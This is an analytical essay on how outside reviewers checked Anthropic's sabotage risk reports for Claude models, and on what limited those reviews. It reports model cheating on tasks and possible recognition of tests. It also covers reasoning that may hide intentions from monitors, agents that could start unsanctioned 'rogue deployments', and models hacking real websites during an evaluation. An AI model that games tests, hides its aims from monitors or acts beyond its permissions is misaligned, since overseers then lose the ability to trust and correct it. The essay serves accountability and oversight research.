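Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and understand how such tests can mislead. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It consults its board about the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. It can divide a report among several reviewers, provided at least one of them sees each section, so it is possible that no outsider has read the whole report.

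External review is required if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Neither condition applied to METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had concluded that both models were below that threshold and the Trust could not require a review until April 2026.

### Two reviews of the 2025 pilot

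In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the kind of report it expected to need for more dangerous models. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Nothing in the company's policy depended on this conclusion, because the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. The writers had less reason to understate the risk than if a launch had been at stake.

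Anthropic asked for two reviews, which came from its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader linked its work to an internal review requirement in an earlier version of the company's policy. One of the report's authors compared the two reviews in another talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

| | Stress-Testing Team | METR |
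|---|---|---|
| Relationship to Anthropic | Employees | Outside non-profit with no financial relationship |
| Access | The same information as the report's writers | The unredacted report, some internal material, and answers from staff |
| Checks | Checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results | Asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, then followed up on the answers |
| View of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed |
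| Disagreements | Some of the report's framing | Three significant and nine minor objections |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both sets of reviewers also doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The two verdicts were not fully independent, because METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review soon after starting its own. METR may have judged the report more favourably after seeing that Anthropic's internal reviewers accepted its conclusion.

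METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains its objections in detail. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitors that read its written reasoning would probably detect a dangerous motive. METR replied that a model might act on a simple motive without writing about it, so finding no dangerous motive in the written reasoning would be less reassuring.

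METR's second significant objection was that Opus 4 might have recognised some of the safety tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with the training data of later models. METR thought none of these objections was serious enough to overturn the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

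Some of the minor objections were that Anthropic had overstated its evidence. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks because it was easy to trick with malicious instructions. METR thought this was barely any evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant and 17 minor objections. Some objections in the final version were new, so more than half of the original 23 must have disappeared. Anthropic had revised parts of the report and answered other points in conversation. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern, and thought more time could have settled some disagreements. They also said the exercise had led to changes in Anthropic's training methods meant to make a model's written reasoning more trustworthy.

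### An answer that changed under questioning

METR's most useful discovery came from its list of assumptions. It asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do.

Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

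There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest. The people who gave it may not have known every detail of how the model was trained, and a company trying to hide the problem would probably not have investigated it and reported back. The second reviewer corrected the company's own misunderstanding, but a less persistent reviewer would have accepted the first answer.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could check the company's candour by comparing the two accounts. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company.

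One interview is very little evidence. If 20% of the relevant staff could have contradicted an answer, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have an 80% chance of missing the problem. Ten interviews would reduce that to about 11%. The method is good and other reviewers could copy it, but METR had little chance to use it.

The Stress-Testing Team's review is also an imperfect test of what employees say in private. Anthropic had commissioned both reviews as a trial of a future accountability process and published them with the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote the team's review, may well have had the public in mind. The review can't show whether they would have been blunter in a memo for the chief executive alone.

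The reviewers' agreement also did not settle how large the risk was, since two readers can accept the same risk label with quite different probabilities in mind. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the same review. In August 2026, Anthropic treated a move from one of these labels to the other as a change in its assessment, though the variation had looked harmless in 2025.

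### The review of Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was more critical of the reasoning.

METR's first major objection was that Anthropic's tests might be missing misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and methods of detecting cheating. If Anthropic's assessment missed some of the ways the model cheats, it might have missed other faults too. METR also worried that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios.

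The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, since it relied mainly on the survey of sixteen employees.

| Anthropic's main claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agreed |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agreed |
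| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under existing safeguards | Agreed |

METR's uncertainty about the third claim weakens the second, because finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the assessment could have detected such goals. METR said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that the people who approved the release did not have.

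METR thought all five of Anthropic's redactions were justified. It would have changed only one label, to add that a redaction made for public safety also protected operational security. It thought "intellectual property" was an appropriate label for the other four, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

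METR learned more from asking over two dozen questions, and some of the answers were in neither version of the report. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. METR also learned that an automated scan for bad incentives in the training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that staff then did basic manual checks on those.

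A reviewer who compared only the public and confidential versions would have missed both facts. These facts are modest evidence that staff are franker in conversation than in a document, although the first was easy to admit because it made the model look less dangerous. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such private answers in its report.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the review of the original. Readers could therefore see which criticisms Anthropic had addressed in its revisions, whereas for the 2025 pilot they had only the totals.

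METR was harshest about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where it accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. In all three reviews, METR criticised the arguments but agreed with the conclusions. Anthropic may have been right each time and argued its case badly. But a reviewer that needs a company's cooperation may also find it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. METR ran its own tests, which makes the first explanation more likely, but its publication terms make the second hard to rule out.

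### What METR was free to publish

METR worked on the 2025 pilot under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication but made no changes. METR understood informally that the check was for leaks of confidential information, not for approval of the review's conclusions.

The terms for the Opus 4.6 review were stricter in that Anthropic could veto the whole publication, a power it also had over the review of the automated-research section. METR reported only one change from the publication check of the Opus 4.6 review: it reworded a minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

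A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the Opus 4.6 review, that it was under way, so people would probably have asked why if no review had appeared. METR wants future checks to cover only redactions.

METR got better terms for a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies had no right to approve.

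METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's sabotage reports, which address a different question. METR chose its question itself instead of reviewing a company's answer.

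Even so, each company could withdraw silently at any time before approving the release of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the report left out some interesting supporting details as a result.

METR also admitted that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but its need for access gives it some of the same incentives as a paid consultant. One commenter on the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.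 METR's unusual openness about this makes its other statements easier to trust, but readers still can't tell what it omitted.

### The filters that nobody had checked

A reviewer can only check a report against what the company knows, which is sometimes incomplete. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

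A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review, so staff who examined the ordinary records would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In its August report, the company admitted that it had not considered the contractor platforms in February, and it raised the February rating to low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the gap as one the company had not noticed earlier.

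If that is right, the people who wrote the February report were candid but mistaken. A second reader could have compared every sentence with their beliefs and found no difference. METR's review of the report would not have found the gap either, because it covered only the section on automated research. Finding the gap required a different check, such as comparing a list of all the ways people could reach the models with a list of the places where the filters ran. An internal auditor could have done this without knowing any biology.

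After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had written on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly worrying misuse.

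Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. But the search depended heavily on Sonnet 5, and staff could not read a dangerous conversation that it had failed to flag. Anthropic also accepted that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. thezvi gave another example. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records.

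The August report is better evidence of candour than the February one, because Anthropic volunteered an embarrassing failure and lowered its opinion of its own earlier work. thezvi thought somewhat better of the company after reading it, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst problems. An external reviewer could test that assumption, but when the August report came out, the Trust had not used its power to request a review.

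Anthropic published the 24-minute review by its own model, Mythos 5, which could read staff messages. The review described the section it examined as candid and largely faithful, but said one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also said that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth adding detail on the first two.

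The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in the report that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had chosen "low" because of greater uncertainty, but it did not mention the disagreement.

In principle, comparing a report with staff messages is a more direct test of candour than anything METR reported doing. But here the reviewer was a model that Anthropic had built, and the report was about the danger from models like it. Outsiders would need to see some of the same messages to judge how much the reviewer missed.

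### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company instead of waiting for a finished report. These evaluators could ask about training methods while training was under way, and might notice when two teams had different ideas about where the filters ran.

Anthropic had already tried something similar before the pledge, when one of its employees arranged for METR to test the company's defences from the inside. METR published some of the findings in its report on the four companies. The test came from an employee's initiative, so METR did not have a standing right of access.

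OpenAI gave four organisations access in November, but Apollo Research's terms restrict its contact with employees and its use of what they say. In 2025 METR was able to approach Anthropic's employees privately, which is a better way to learn what they believe. OpenAI's staff may also be wary of outsiders after the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, who said it had objected to how he communicated with METR.

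Apollo's terms are better than METR's four-company arrangement in one important way. Apollo can at least announce that OpenAI has refused to confirm something, whereas under METR's arrangement a company could have left without the public learning that it had taken part.
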